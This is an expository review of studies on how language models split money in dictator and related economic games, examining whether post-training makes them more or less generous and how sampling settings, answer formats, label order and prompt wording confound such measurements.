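Older studies had already found that trained assistants were generous. The models they tested are now several generations out of date, so these studies matter here mainly as history and because people still use them to argue about what training does.

Johnson and Obradovich (2023) had four OpenAI models play dictator games. Only the most capable model shared much, at rates similar to those of people playing with other people. It gave considerably less to the human experimenter or to a charity than to other AI agents, which one would not expect from a model trained simply to please humans. Capability is an obvious confound, because a weaker model may give little either because it is selfish or because it hasn't understood the rules of the game. Comparing four models of different sizes can't separate those explanations from an effect of training.

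Mei and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT with a large pool of human players in several classic games, including the dictator game. Where ChatGPT's choices differed from typical human choices, they tended to be more altruistic and cooperative. This study also compared finished assistants with people.

Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, came closer to the question by testing OpenAI's GPT-3 models with and without instruction training. They wrote short stories with the structure of a game and turned each into a multiple-choice question. In the dictator stories, the options were a split that favoured the recipient, an equal split and a split that favoured the giver. Larger instruction-trained models put more probability on the equal split than smaller ones did, and they also tended to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.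 Size made little difference among the models without instruction training. Chan and colleagues concluded that instruction training plays a crucial role.

That conclusion is about how cooperation changes with model size, so it doesn't show whether training raised or lowered cooperation. In an invented example, the untrained models choose the equal split 60% of the time at every size, while the trained ones go from 30% at the smallest size to 55% at the largest. Cooperation rises with size only in the trained models, just as the study found, but training has lowered it at every size. Measuring the effect of training requires comparing trained and untrained models of the same size.

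The stories are also a problem. In one dictator scenario, which the researchers present as a good example, a wealthy man called Charles wants to help a childhood friend in financial trouble. A model that picks a generous option here may only have understood the story. The researchers also checked samples of the machine-written stories that their hired raters had approved, and disagreed with the raters in 28% of cases for the dictator and ultimatum games and 85% for the prisoner's dilemma. The models chose much the same way whether the text described a single meeting or an endless series of them, a difference that should matter a great deal to a player thinking about payoffs.

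In a smaller test, Chan and colleagues had one model, text-davinci-003, advise a character in the story. Its first advice was cooperative in 29 of 36 dialogues. The Llama 3.3 results suggest that advice about someone else's money may be a poor guide to what a model does with its own.

### A model with the wrong label

Even comparing trained and untrained versions of a model reveals little about RLHF unless we know what the training was. For a while, many researchers were wrong about how OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002, one of the most widely studied models of the time.

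The mistake was discovered in connection with a different behaviour, "mode collapse", in which a model becomes very confident and gives nearly the same answer again and again. A post on the forum LessWrong had described this behaviour in text-davinci-002 and attributed it to RLHF in its title. The follow-up, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, retracted that label because OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF. The author had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and none had objected.

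The confusion was understandable because OpenAI had published a paper describing how it used RLHF to make its InstructGPT models, and it used the same name for the models it sold. It mentioned only in a side note on its website that the commercial versions used a "similar but slightly different" method with the same human feedback data. OpenAI later explained that this method, which it called FeedME, trains a model on answers written by people and on answers from other models that human raters scored 7 out of 7. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* makes the same distinction, describing text-davinci-002 as a product of supervised fine-tuning and its successor, text-davinci-003, as a true RLHF model.

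So text-davinci-002 counts as an SFT model, though a borderline one. People's ratings determined which machine-written answers it was trained on, but it learned by copying those answers, and no reward model scored its own answers. According to a comment under the LessWrong post, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said the highly rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up habits from RLHF indirectly.

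Researchers had blamed RLHF for mode collapse when text-davinci-002 was mislabelled as an RLHF model. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* found more mode collapse in text-davinci-002 than in models that had been trained with RLHF, some of which gave more varied answers than base models. Supervised training turned out to be at least as responsible for mode collapse as RLHF. The same could easily be true of reduced giving, especially since most of the fall that Liu and colleagues measured in donation games came at the SFT stage.

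The correction also affects how to read the GPT-3 results. Chan and colleagues credit instruction training and cite the InstructGPT paper, so a reader could take their result as evidence about RLHF. But OpenAI listed several of the smaller instruction-trained models and text-davinci-002 under FeedME, a supervised method. Only text-davinci-003 is a confirmed RLHF model. The models in the size trend are therefore largely supervised, with a different training method at the top end. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 wouldn't isolate the effect of RLHF either, because OpenAI warned that even models trained with the same method might have used different data.

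Labels are no clearer for current models. Polachek and colleagues report results for "GPT-5.1" and "Opus 4.1", but their appendix lists the model identifiers for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. The name DeepSeek-R1 also refers to different models in different studies. Polachek and colleagues tested the full commercial model, which offered 4% in the ultimatum game, while Araujo and Uhlig tested a smaller model distilled from it, which offered 33%. The prompts also differed, so nobody can tell how much of that gap comes from the model.

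Comparing successive releases from one company doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. In the dictator game, OpenAI's models went from 15% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 49% (GPT-4), 46% (GPT-4o) and 31% (GPT-5.1). A new release can differ from the old one in size, training text, SFT examples and preference training all at once, so RLHF could explain either the rise to GPT-4 or the fall afterwards.

### How both findings can be true

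Suppose that people give 28% in a dictator game, roughly the real average, while an invented assistant gives 45% and its base model gave 54%. The assistant's lead of 17 points over people then has two parts:

assistant − people = (assistant − base) + (base − people)

17 = −9 + 26

A study that compares assistants with people measures only the 17 on the left. The effect of post-training is the first term on the right, which can't be calculated without knowing how much the base model gave. If the base model had given 20%, post-training would have raised giving by 25 points, but the difference between the assistant and people would still be 17 points (25 − 8).

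This shows that the two sets of findings don't contradict each other, but not that GPT-4o or Sonnet 4.5 gives less than its base model. The real data also differ from the example. The base models that Liu and colleagues tested did donate in 54% of decisions, but the trained versions donated in only about 10%, not the example's 45%. Those were small models playing long matches against copies of themselves, whereas the assistants in this section are mostly larger and made a single decision. None of the assistants that Araujo and Uhlig or Polachek and colleagues tested is in any of the seven lineages, so no model has all three numbers yet.

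In the assistant studies, GPT-4 gave almost half the money even after reading that it would earn more by giving less. OpenAI probably used RLHF on GPT-4, so RLHF probably doesn't always leave a model stingy. GPT-5 mini offered only 7.5%, so post-training as a whole doesn't always make a model generous.

For most models, though, an assistant's giving share is almost no evidence of how post-training changed it. GPT-4 gave 49%, so post-training could have lowered its giving by as much as 51 points or raised it by as much as 49. DeepSeek-R1 is the exception because it gave practically nothing as a dictator. Its base model couldn't have given less than zero, so under that prompt post-training must have either reduced giving or left it near zero. But DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so even a proven fall could have come from reinforcement learning on correct solutions rather than from RLHF.

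## Is a base model that gives half its money generous, or answering at random?

A base model that gives away half its money on average may be generous, but a model that picked numbers between 0 and 100 at random would have the same average. Training tends to make answers less random, so if a base model's high giving is partly noise, its giving will fall as the noise goes away, even if the model is no less generous than before.

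The seven base models donated about 54% of the time on average. Their choices don't look much like generosity, though the published results can't settle the question. Two models behaved roughly like a coin flip in the donation game. Three chose the cooperative option almost every time in nearly every game, perhaps because of how the researchers labelled it. The other two hardly donated at all.

### How researchers get an answer

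A base model only continues text, so a researcher has to turn the continuation into a move. The simplest way is to let the model write freely and have a program look for a number. An assistant will usually name an amount, such as 30 points. A base model may do the same, but it may also repeat the instructions, invent a second question or start a textbook discussion of the dictator game. The researcher has to throw away answers without a usable number, and the rest may not be typical.

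Suppose a base model writes 100 continuations, and 40 of them state an amount to give, averaging 50% of the money. The other 60 are prose, mostly explaining that a self-interested player keeps everything. The measured giving share is 50%, but it would be 20% if the researcher counted the prose as gifts of zero. Without any assumption about the missing 60, the true share could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. The estimate for an assistant that answers properly 98 times out of 100 has almost none of this uncertainty.

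West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, handled invalid outputs well in a test of random numbers. They removed them, kept sampling until they had 1,500 valid numbers from each model, and reported that the removed share was small for every model. Liu and colleagues do not report this share for their games.

A researcher can instead offer labelled options, such as A for donating and B for keeping, and accept only those. This wastes fewer answers, but a model that hasn't understood the game still has to pick one, and it may prefer a particular label. If it picks A 90% of the time whatever A stands for, it will look very generous when A means donating and very selfish when the labels are swapped. A preference for the option that comes first or last has the same effect. In Liu and colleagues' games, the models chose from labels like these after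 writing their rationales.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers with access to the model itself can read off the probability of each allowed answer without having it generate text. West and Potts did this for rock-paper-scissors by adding up the probabilities of the tokens that could begin each move and rescaling the totals to sum to 100%. This gives the whole distribution, with no sampling noise.

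Rescaling can hide how little probability a model put on the valid answers. If "donate" has a probability of 1.2% and "keep" has 0.8%, the rescaled donation rate is 60%, even though the model put 98% of its probability on something else. This is a risk with base models, which Shapira and colleagues found often put little probability on valid answer tokens when the prompt has no fixed structure. Numerical answers add another problem because some models write numbers one digit at a time, so the probability of "5" includes gifts of 50 as well as gifts of 5.

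Reading the first token also gives the model no chance to write a rationale, which might change its choice. West and Potts used the probabilities to decide the opponent's move and to measure how predictable each model was. They took the model's own move from its written answer, which they consider a better indication of its behaviour.

### What random answers do to the average

Suppose a base model and the assistant trained from it both give 20 of their 100 points when they answer the question properly. The base model answers at random 80% of the time, with every number from 0 to 100 equally likely, so its random answers average 50. The assistant answers at random only 5% of the time.

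base model: 0.80 × 50 + 0.20 × 20 = 44

assistant: 0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 20 = 21.5

Training appears to have lowered giving by 22.5 points, although both models give the same amount whenever they answer properly.

Random answers pull the average towards 50, so reducing noise can also create a false increase in giving. If both models would give 70 points when not answering at random, the base model averages 54 and the assistant 69. The same reduction in noise then looks like a 15-point rise in generosity.

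Later stages of training have this problem too. In the long donation games, the SFT models donated about 14% of the time and the final checkpoints about 10%. Suppose both would donate 8% of the time when answering properly and half the time when answering at random. If the SFT models answered at random 14% of the time and the final checkpoints 5%, their measured donation rates would be 13.9% and 10.1%. The small fall after SFT could therefore come entirely from a drop in random answers.

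### Do the seven base models look random?

In a game with two options, random answers produce a cooperation rate of 50%. The base models' average donation rate stayed near 54% whatever the payoffs, as we would expect if their answers didn't depend on the question.

But the same base models volunteered in 70% to 81% of decisions in the volunteer game, depending on the cost, and joined the joint project in about 87%, whereas choosing at random would give about 50% in each. These figures are averages, and the models differed widely.

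InternLM2's base model fits the noise explanation best. It took the cooperative option between 36% and 44% of the time in all five games where everyone faces the same two options, and its rates hardly responded to payoffs in any of them. This looks like a coin weighted slightly towards the uncooperative option. (It did cooperate less when it could see a longer history, so its answers were not completely random.)

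Zephyr's base model had rates close to 50% in the donation, public goods and volunteer games. If it had the same underlying tendency to donate as its SFT model, it would have to answer at random about 90% of the time to reach its measured donation rate. Its response to payoffs should then be a tenth of the SFT model's, or about half a point across the range of benefits. The measured response was one point, well within the variation between runs. However, the base model joined the joint project 73% of the time, which simple coin flipping can't explain.

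SmolLM2's base model cooperated more than 99% of the time in all five games, but in the claims game it claimed an average of only 4 on the scale from 0 to 100. It is hard to think of a motive that fits both results. A generous player has no reason to claim the minimum, since that tends to leave both players poor. A player who followed the theoretical argument for claiming the minimum would never donate in a one-off game, and would be unlikely to be the most cooperative player in every other game.

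A preference for the first label would explain both results. *The Memory Curse* (Liu et al.), whose framework the newer experiment partly reuses, used the label A0 for contributing in the public goods game and A3 for the highest claim in the claims game. A model that always chose A0 would contribute every time and never make a high claim. The base models of Tülu-3 and DeepSeekMath show a weaker version of this pattern, with near-total cooperation in most games and average claims of about 27 and 32.

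These three lineages produced most of the average fall in donations after SFT, so if a label preference explains their base models' behaviour, most of that fall has little to do with generosity. The label preference is a guess, because Liu and colleagues don't report the labels they used in the newer experiment, where the claims game had up to 64 possible claims. They also don't report a test with the labels swapped.

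The base models of OLMo-3 and Nemotron-Cascade are the clearest evidence against random answering. They donated less than 2% of the time on average but joined the joint project at least 96% of the time. OLMo-3's base model also volunteered 83% of the time when volunteering cost an eighth of the benefit, and only 30% when it cost seven eighths. Neither a coin flip nor a fixed preference for one label can produce that response to cost. OLMo-3's SFT model responded much less. The two base models look more like self-interested players, since joining and volunteering can pay off within a round while donating never does.

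OLMo-3's base model may also have copied the history it was shown. At the most favourable setting of the public goods game, it contributed 20% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 24 points across the five runs. Each run contained 1,600 decisions, so independent random answers would give a standard deviation of only about 1 point. The model more likely continued whatever pattern appeared early in the match. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues suggest that assistants behave similarly, with another refusal to cooperate becoming more likely as refusals fill the prompt.

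### Telling the explanations apart

A few easy checks would distinguish between these explanations without any new training. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone is true, but more than one could easily apply to a real model.

| Check | Random answers | Preference for a label | Generosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the labels of the two options | Rate stays near 50% | Rate flips, for example from 90% to 10% | Rate stays the same |
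| Ask what each choice would pay | Right only by chance | Right only when the preferred label is correct | Mostly right |
| Make giving useless to everyone | No change | No change | Giving falls sharply |
| Raise the benefit to others | No change | No change | Giving probably rises |

Swapping the labels also lets researchers correct for label preference by averaging the two results. If a model donates 95% of the time when A means donating and 25% of the time when B does, it strongly prefers the label A. The average, 60%, is a better estimate of its tendency to donate than either rate alone, although a very strong label preference can hide that tendency completely.

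Comprehension questions should cover each player's payoff, such as how many points the donor and the recipients would have after a donation. If the model answers incorrectly, that is a good reason to treat its choices as noise. Correct answers are less informative, because a model may work out the payoffs and still default to a particular option label.

The most direct check is a donation game in which the benefit is set to zero, so that donors lose points without helping anyone. Suppose a base model donates 54% of the time in the normal game and 50% of the time in this one. Then the benefit to others accounts for only 4 percentage points of its donation rate. Liu and colleagues never tested this case, since a donation in their games always gave others more than it cost the donor.

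If a model gives the same amount whatever the payoffs, that is weaker evidence of random answering than it seems, because people sometimes do the same. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), whose experiment Liu and colleagues cite, detected no effect of a higher return on people's contributions in a one-shot public goods game. Economists have also had to separate altruism from noise in human players. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) did this by varying the contributor's cost and the benefit to others separately, over ten one-shot decisions without feedback.

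### Temperature and the likeliest answer

Even if a model's probabilities are fixed, its measured giving depends on how the researcher samples from them. At temperature 1, the model picks each answer with the probability it assigns to that answer. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so a temperature below 1 favours the more likely answers. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Truncated sampling drops unlikely tokens. For example, a "top-p" setting of 0.8 keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 80%, and discards the rest.

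These settings can reverse a comparison when a model's average answer differs from its most likely one. For example, a base model might give nothing with probability 45%, half with probability 37% and everything with probability 18%, while the assistant version gives 30 points with probability 85% and nothing with probability 15%. For simplicity, this example assumes each answer is a single token.

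| Sampling setting | Base model gives | Assistant gives | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 36.5 | 25.5 | -11.0 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 32.0 | 27.7 | -4.3 |
| Temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.8 | 21.5 | 30.0 | +8.5 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 30.0 | +30.0 |

With different decoding settings, one researcher could find that training made this model less generous and another that it made it much more generous, even if both calculated correctly. Temperature 1 is the natural choice for estimating the average of the model's own distribution. Greedy decoding shows only the single most likely reply, so repeating the prompt adds no information.

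Liu and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.8, which can make a moderate preference look absolute. Suppose a model has only two possible answers and a 75% chance of donating. If the software applies temperature before top-p, as is usual, the temperature raises that chance to about 83%. Because this exceeds 80%, top-p discards the other answer, and the model donates every time. The same happens with any preference above about 73%. If the model's chance of donating fell from 75% to 25%, its measured donation rate would therefore fall from 100% to zero.

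This may partly explain why several base models' rates were so close to 0% or 100%. A model can still give mixed answers, because each model wrote a rationale first, and different rationales lead to different probabilities for the final label. It would still be useful to measure the fall from base to SFT at temperature 1 without truncation.

### Are trained models less random?

The noise argument holds only if training makes a model's answers more predictable. West and Potts tested this on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, comparing the base model with Tülu-3 after SFT, Tülu-3 after DPO, the full Tülu-3 release (which adds reinforcement learning), and Meta's Instruct model. The smaller base, SFT and DPO models belong to the same Tülu-3 lineage that Liu and colleagues used in the donation game.

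When the researchers asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, 7 was the most frequent answer from both the base and the trained models. The trained models chose it far more often, and Meta's Instruct model chose it most of the time. The base models' answers were much more evenly spread. Among the trained models, the SFT version's answers were the most even.

West and Potts also had the models play hide and seek with seven hiding places. The opponent could see the model's probabilities and always searched the likeliest place. It would find a perfectly random player 14% of the time. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the opponent found each model.

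| Model | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 33.1 | 24.5 |
| Tülu-3 after SFT | 59.1 | 46.9 |
| Tülu-3 after DPO | 75.0 | 65.1 |
| Full Tülu-3 | 77.6 | 66.8 |
| Llama Instruct | 56.5 | 69.0 |

The models became more predictable after SFT and more predictable again after DPO, so a comparison that starts from the SFT model still has the noise problem. The results were similar in rock-paper-scissors, where the base models usually gave their most likely move a probability of around 50%, while the larger Instruct model became almost completely predictable in some rounds. None of these comparisons isolates RLHF, although West and Potts name it as an example of the techniques they mean.

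A model can become more predictable without becoming less generous. For example, an assistant that always splits the money evenly is perfectly predictable and gives half. In these tasks, the models were also told to be random or rewarded for it. A dictator game does neither, so a base model may be less random when it divides money than when it chooses where to hide.

In the number task, West and Potts raised the smaller trained models' temperature, to as high as 3, to make their answers as varied as the base model's. Even with at least as much overall variety, the trained models still chose numbers less evenly than the base model, because much of the extra probability went to invalid answers. Raising the temperature in a giving experiment would therefore bring back the problem of discarded answers.

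### When a base model plays the assistant

Developers wrap messages to an assistant in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show who is speaking. A researcher who uses the same template with a base model may get an imitation of an assistant. The model's training data probably includes many dialogues, and after a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the most likely continuation is what an assistant would write.

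In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests in a dialogue format and counted replies that opened with phrases such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions. Both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing at random.

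The prompt format mattered a good deal. The small Qwen 1.5 base model gave usable answers with its own chat template, but Gemma 2 mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense until the researchers slightly altered the template's markers. In a follow-up test they describe in the comments, Pythia, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". It refused all of them when the prompt opened with a sentence describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, though many of those refusals were claims of incompetence. Kissane and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact rates, because small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output a lot.

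The prompt's format could also change how much a base model gives. Suppose it gives 28% when the prompt looks like a transcript of an experiment with people, but 45% when the prompt opens an assistant's turn. If the trained assistant also gives 45%, training appears to raise giving by 17 points when compared with the first prompt, but not at all when compared with the second. Using the same turn markers for both models keeps the input constant, but the base model is then partly predicting what an assistant would do.

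Recent base models may also have learned about assistants from their training text. Web pages collected after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contain many of its answers, and some developers add such material on purpose. A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* cites Qwen2's technical report, which says the pretraining data included text generated by earlier Qwen models and instructions paired with answers. A "base" model trained this way has already had something like supervised fine-tuning.

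Nemotron-Cascade's base model is Qwen3, a successor to Qwen2. If Qwen3's developers used data similar to Qwen2's, the base model's donation rate of about 1% may already reflect text written by AI assistants, and comparing it with the SFT model would miss part of that text's effect on giving. Older models are less likely to have this problem. LLaMA 1's web text predates ChatGPT, yet the model refused about half of the harmful requests, though in short, blunt statements quite unlike its chat version's long moral explanations. It also sometimes just repeated the instruction, so more of its answers in a giving experiment would probably be noise.

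## How much does giving depend on the wording of the prompt?

Wording alone can move an assistant's gift from almost nothing to half the money. The largest shifts are about as big as the fall in donations that came with SFT in the seven lineages, and roughly ten times the average fall that followed it. Other models hardly respond to wording at all. (The comparison is loose, because the donation figures are cooperation rates, while most wording studies measure giving shares.)

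### Playing, role-playing and advising

The clearest measurements come from *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper that tested ten open-weight assistants on three versions of the dictator game. In the first-person version, the model divides a pot between itself and the user. In the second, it takes the role of Player A, who divides the pot with Player B. In the third, it only advises Player A. The table shows the percentage of the pot offered in each version, calculated from the paper's regressions for answers without a written justification.

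| Model | Advising Player A | First person | Role of Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6 | 29 | 51 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 46 | 45 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1 | 16 | 44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30 | 36 | 44 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35 | 34 | 47 |
| Phi 4 | 52 | 54 | 45 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44 | 49 | 49 |
| OLMo 2 | 53 | 51 | 54 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

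For three models, the average donation differed by more than 40 points between the prompt versions that produced the least and the most giving. For the median model, the difference was about 13 points, which is still three times the average change in donations after SFT. The size of the pot made almost no difference.

A tendency to please the user might explain why the models recommended giving little, but it doesn't explain all the results. Advice to keep the money pleases Player A, and in the first-person version the user receives the gift. Llama 3.3 showed a similar gap in the ultimatum game, where it offered far less of a human user's money than of its own. But both Mistral Small models gave most when they played Player A and the recipient was an absent stranger rather than the user.

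Results from a control game suggest that these shifts are not just general instability in the models' answers. In the "pie game", one player cuts the pot in two and the other chooses a piece, so a fair player and a selfish player should both cut it in half. The models did so almost regardless of wording, and changing the perspective moved their answers by about 4 points at most. The large effects appeared only where fairness and self-interest conflict.

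Some models may have misread the dictator game, though. In this version, Player B can reject the offer, but Player A, the dictator, then keeps the whole pot and so loses nothing. Phi 4 still justified an offer of 40% by saying that people commonly accept that much. Gemma 3 defended its low offers as a bet that Player B would accept something over nothing. Both arguments belong to the ultimatum game, so some of the even splits may reflect caution rather than generosity.

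### System prompts and personas

Companies that run an assistant usually give it a system prompt, standing instructions that come before the user's message. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) asked eight assistants to divide $10 with another participant under eight different system prompts. One was empty, three were very short, and four were the long prompts of the commercial DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini assistants. They wrote ten neutral versions of the game instructions and ran each ten times so that the results would not depend on one phrasing.

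Most models typically split the money evenly, whatever the system prompt. The short prompts changed little except in Mixtral. But DeepSeek's long prompt made DeepSeek, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3 clearly more generous, and Grok's did the same for all of these except DeepSeek. Claude's prompt had no significant effect on any model. These prompts were written for general use and presumably never mention dividing money, but such prompts can still change how much a model gives.

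Einwiller and colleagues plot the answers but don't give average shares, so the shifts are hard to compare with the effect of a training stage measured in points. They also describe Llama inconsistently, listing it both among the models whose answers shifted under the long prompts and among those that did not change significantly.

The same study varied the sum and the unit. People tend to give a smaller share of a larger sum, but Gemini's gifts rose strongly as the sum grew. Gemini also gave much more when the prompt had "BTC" as the unit than when it had "Bitcoin", the same currency. DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an even split throughout, so the rise with larger sums was specific to Gemini in this experiment.

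*Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024) studied personas, which are descriptions of who the model should pretend to be. Ma ran 10,000 dictator games with each of ten models, and later tested an eleventh. Each game gave the model a random age, sex, income, occupation and personality type, and a random stake of $10 to $100. The prompt described the recipient as a friend, a stranger, or a stranger the dictator would meet afterwards. In half the designs, the dictator could also take money from the recipient.

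The social details had fairly consistent effects across models. Nine of the eleven models gave more to a stranger they would meet than to one they wouldn't, and eight gave less when the rules also allowed them to take money. Other details made some models give more and others less. With a larger stake, six models changed their giving in the same direction as people in human studies, and three changed it in the opposite direction. Llama 3.1 405B gave less when the prompt described it as an introvert, while the 70B version gave more.

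These counts show only the direction of each effect and whether it was statistically significant. With thousands of games per model, even a small effect can be significant. Ma also excluded every game in which the model miscalculated the final payoffs, which removed about 4% of the games for Llama 3.1 70B and 95% for the smallest Qwen model. If one version of the rules leads to more arithmetic mistakes than another, the exclusions could create or hide a difference in giving.

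In the Federal Reserve study, personas mattered much less for most models. Cook and colleagues used 60 detailed fictional personas and collected about 25,000 answers from each of seven models. The choice of persona explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% for any other model. Gemma 3 gave nothing without a persona but often gave something with one. Its average offer also changed by 18.5 points depending on whether the persona description appeared in the system prompt or the user's message.

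### Answer formats, examples and suggested numbers

Changing only the format of the answer may change how much a model gives. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* by having GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and small versions of Llama and Qwen make five decisions from four games, including the dictator, ultimatum and public goods games. Replacing a free numerical answer with a list of 21 options changed the average choice significantly in 11 of 20 comparisons. Giving the model a persona changed it significantly in 36% of 280 comparisons, and occupations had an effect more often than age, sex, education or ethnicity.

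The result for answer formats makes it harder to include base models. A fixed list of options is one of the easier ways to get a usable answer from a base model, but the list may change what the assistant does.

Wang and colleagues also varied the payment rule, the worked example and the size of the stake, but only to test how consistent the models' choices were. Each model divided 100 points over 25 rounds while the value of a point to each player changed, and received a consistency score from 0 to 1. Removing the hypothetical payment rule made little difference. Multiplying the stakes by 1,000 lowered Qwen's score from 0.994 to 0.935 when it divided points with another player. Removing the example lowered the scores of Qwen and DeepSeek and slightly raised GPT-4o's.

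None of this shows whether the models gave more or less, because a player who keeps every point in every round gets a perfect consistency score. But the worked example could easily affect giving, because it describes a player who keeps 90 points and gives away 10, and a model may treat those numbers as a hint.

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, deliberately put such a hint in the prompt. Seven models played a game in which four players each contribute up to 30 points to a project that needs 60 in total. The prompt showed a contribution of 0, 15 or 30 already filled in, followed by one of four sentences telling the model that it could choose another number. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly.

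The pre-filled number received extra probability, but how much depended on the sentence after it. The same model could largely follow the number with one sentence and ignore it with another that meant nearly the same thing. The most permissive sentence weakened the effect. Contributions here are not pure gifts, since a successful project returns them, but a pre-filled amount could presumably affect a model's answer in a dictator game in the same way.

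### Hiding the game

Cook and colleagues disguised the dictator game as a currency trade. A trader holds a position worth $100,000 and may offer it to a large institutional buyer at a discount. The trader loses the amount of the discount if the buyer accepts, and sells at the full market price if the buyer refuses. The discount is mathematically equivalent to the dictator's gift, so a trader who wants the most money should offer none.

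Offers generally moved towards zero as the disguises became more anonymous and looked less like dividing a sum. Both Llama 4 models offered nothing in the currency versions. Judging from the models' written reasoning, the researchers think the disguise works partly by keeping the models from recalling academic work on dictator games.

A simpler explanation for at least some of the change is that the disguise removes the ordinary reasons for sharing while keeping the payoffs the same. Even a kind human trader probably wouldn't offer an institutional buyer a discount, because it's a poor way to be generous. The result shows that the models respond to more than payoffs, but it doesn't show that their even splits in the undisguised game were insincere. Finding these prompts also took substantial trial and error, so we can't assume that rewording typically causes a shift this large.

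### Why a gift can jump from half to nothing

To describe these choices, Cook and colleagues use a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. It assumes that a player likes money but dislikes inequality. If a dictator gives away a fraction p of the pot, the value of that choice to the dictator is:

v(p) = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the money the dictator keeps. The second is a penalty for being ahead, and the third is a penalty for being behind. At most one penalty applies at a time. The weight α measures how much the dictator dislikes having more than the other player, and β how much they dislike having less. (Fehr and Schmidt's own paper uses the two letters the other way round.)

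For any gift up to half the pot, the dictator is ahead or level, so the third term is zero:

v(p) = 1 − p − α(1 − 2p) = (1 − α) + (2α − 1)p

The value therefore changes by 2α − 1 for each point given. The dictator loses one point, but the gap narrows by two because the recipient gains that point, and this adds 2α to the value. If α is above one half, the value rises until the split is even. If α is below one half, the value falls from the first point given, so the dictator keeps everything. If α is exactly one half, every gift from nothing to an even split is equally good.

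When the dictator gives more than half, the value is 1 − p − β(2p − 1), which falls by 1 + 2β per unit increase in p. Giving more than half is therefore never best unless the dictator enjoys having less than the recipient.

With 100 points and α = 0.6, keeping everything is worth 100 − 60 = 40, giving 25 is worth 75 − 30 = 45, and giving 50 is worth 50. With α = 0.4, the same three choices are worth 60, 55 and 50.

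Apart from the borderline case, the formula thus allows only two kinds of dictator, those who give nothing and those who give half. This fits Ma's experiment rather well, since most of the assistants did one or the other. It also explains how a minor rewording could have a large effect. If the new wording lowers α from 0.52 to 0.48, the best gift drops from 50% to zero, while a much larger drop in α, from 2 to 0.6, leaves the gift at 50%. The same would be true of training, so a large stage effect need not come from a large change in how much weight the model puts on fairness.

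Cook and colleagues add random noise to the value of each choice to allow for answers between the two extremes, then estimate the weights from the models' answers. α was between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the nine models with estimates, and 0.17 for the ninth, Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers cite a meta-analysis that estimates the two weights at about 0.42 and 0.49 for people, and conclude that most of the models show more aversion to inequality than people do.

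The estimates of α are hard to take literally. A dictator who is ahead and destroys one of their own points loses that point but gains α from narrowing the gap, so anyone with α above 1 would destroy points to reduce their lead. Nobody has reported assistants doing this. More likely, they follow a simple rule of splitting evenly, which the formula can reproduce only with a large α. A single α also can't describe a model like Llama 4 Scout, which offered 1% as an adviser and about 45% as a player. Without noise, its α would have to be below one half as an adviser and above one half as a player.

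### When wording changes the effect of training

Two checkpoints can still be compared if a change in wording shifts their giving by the same amount. Suppose an SFT model gives 30% and its RLHF version gives 25% under one prompt, and a friendlier prompt raises both by 20 points. The RLHF version gives 5 points less under both prompts, so a researcher could use either one to measure the effect of RLHF.

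If the two checkpoints respond differently to the wording of the prompt, a study with one prompt can get even the direction of the effect wrong. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Prompt | SFT model gives | RLHF model gives | Stage effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Divide the money with the other player" | 40% | 30% | −10 |
| "Advise a player how to divide the money" | 20% | 35% | +15 |

RLHF reduces giving under the first prompt and increases it under the second, so a researcher who used only one of them would report an effect whose direction depended on that choice. More samples wouldn't help, because each result is correct for its own prompt. The average over the two prompts, +2.5 points, doesn't describe the effect under either one.

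The stage effects differ by 25 points, and the same number comes from comparing the effects of wording. Switching from the first prompt to the second raises the RLHF model's giving by 5 points and lowers the SFT model's by 20:

15 − (−10) = 5 − (−20) = 25

The wording studies measure how finished assistants respond to a new prompt, but not how earlier checkpoints of the same models would respond.

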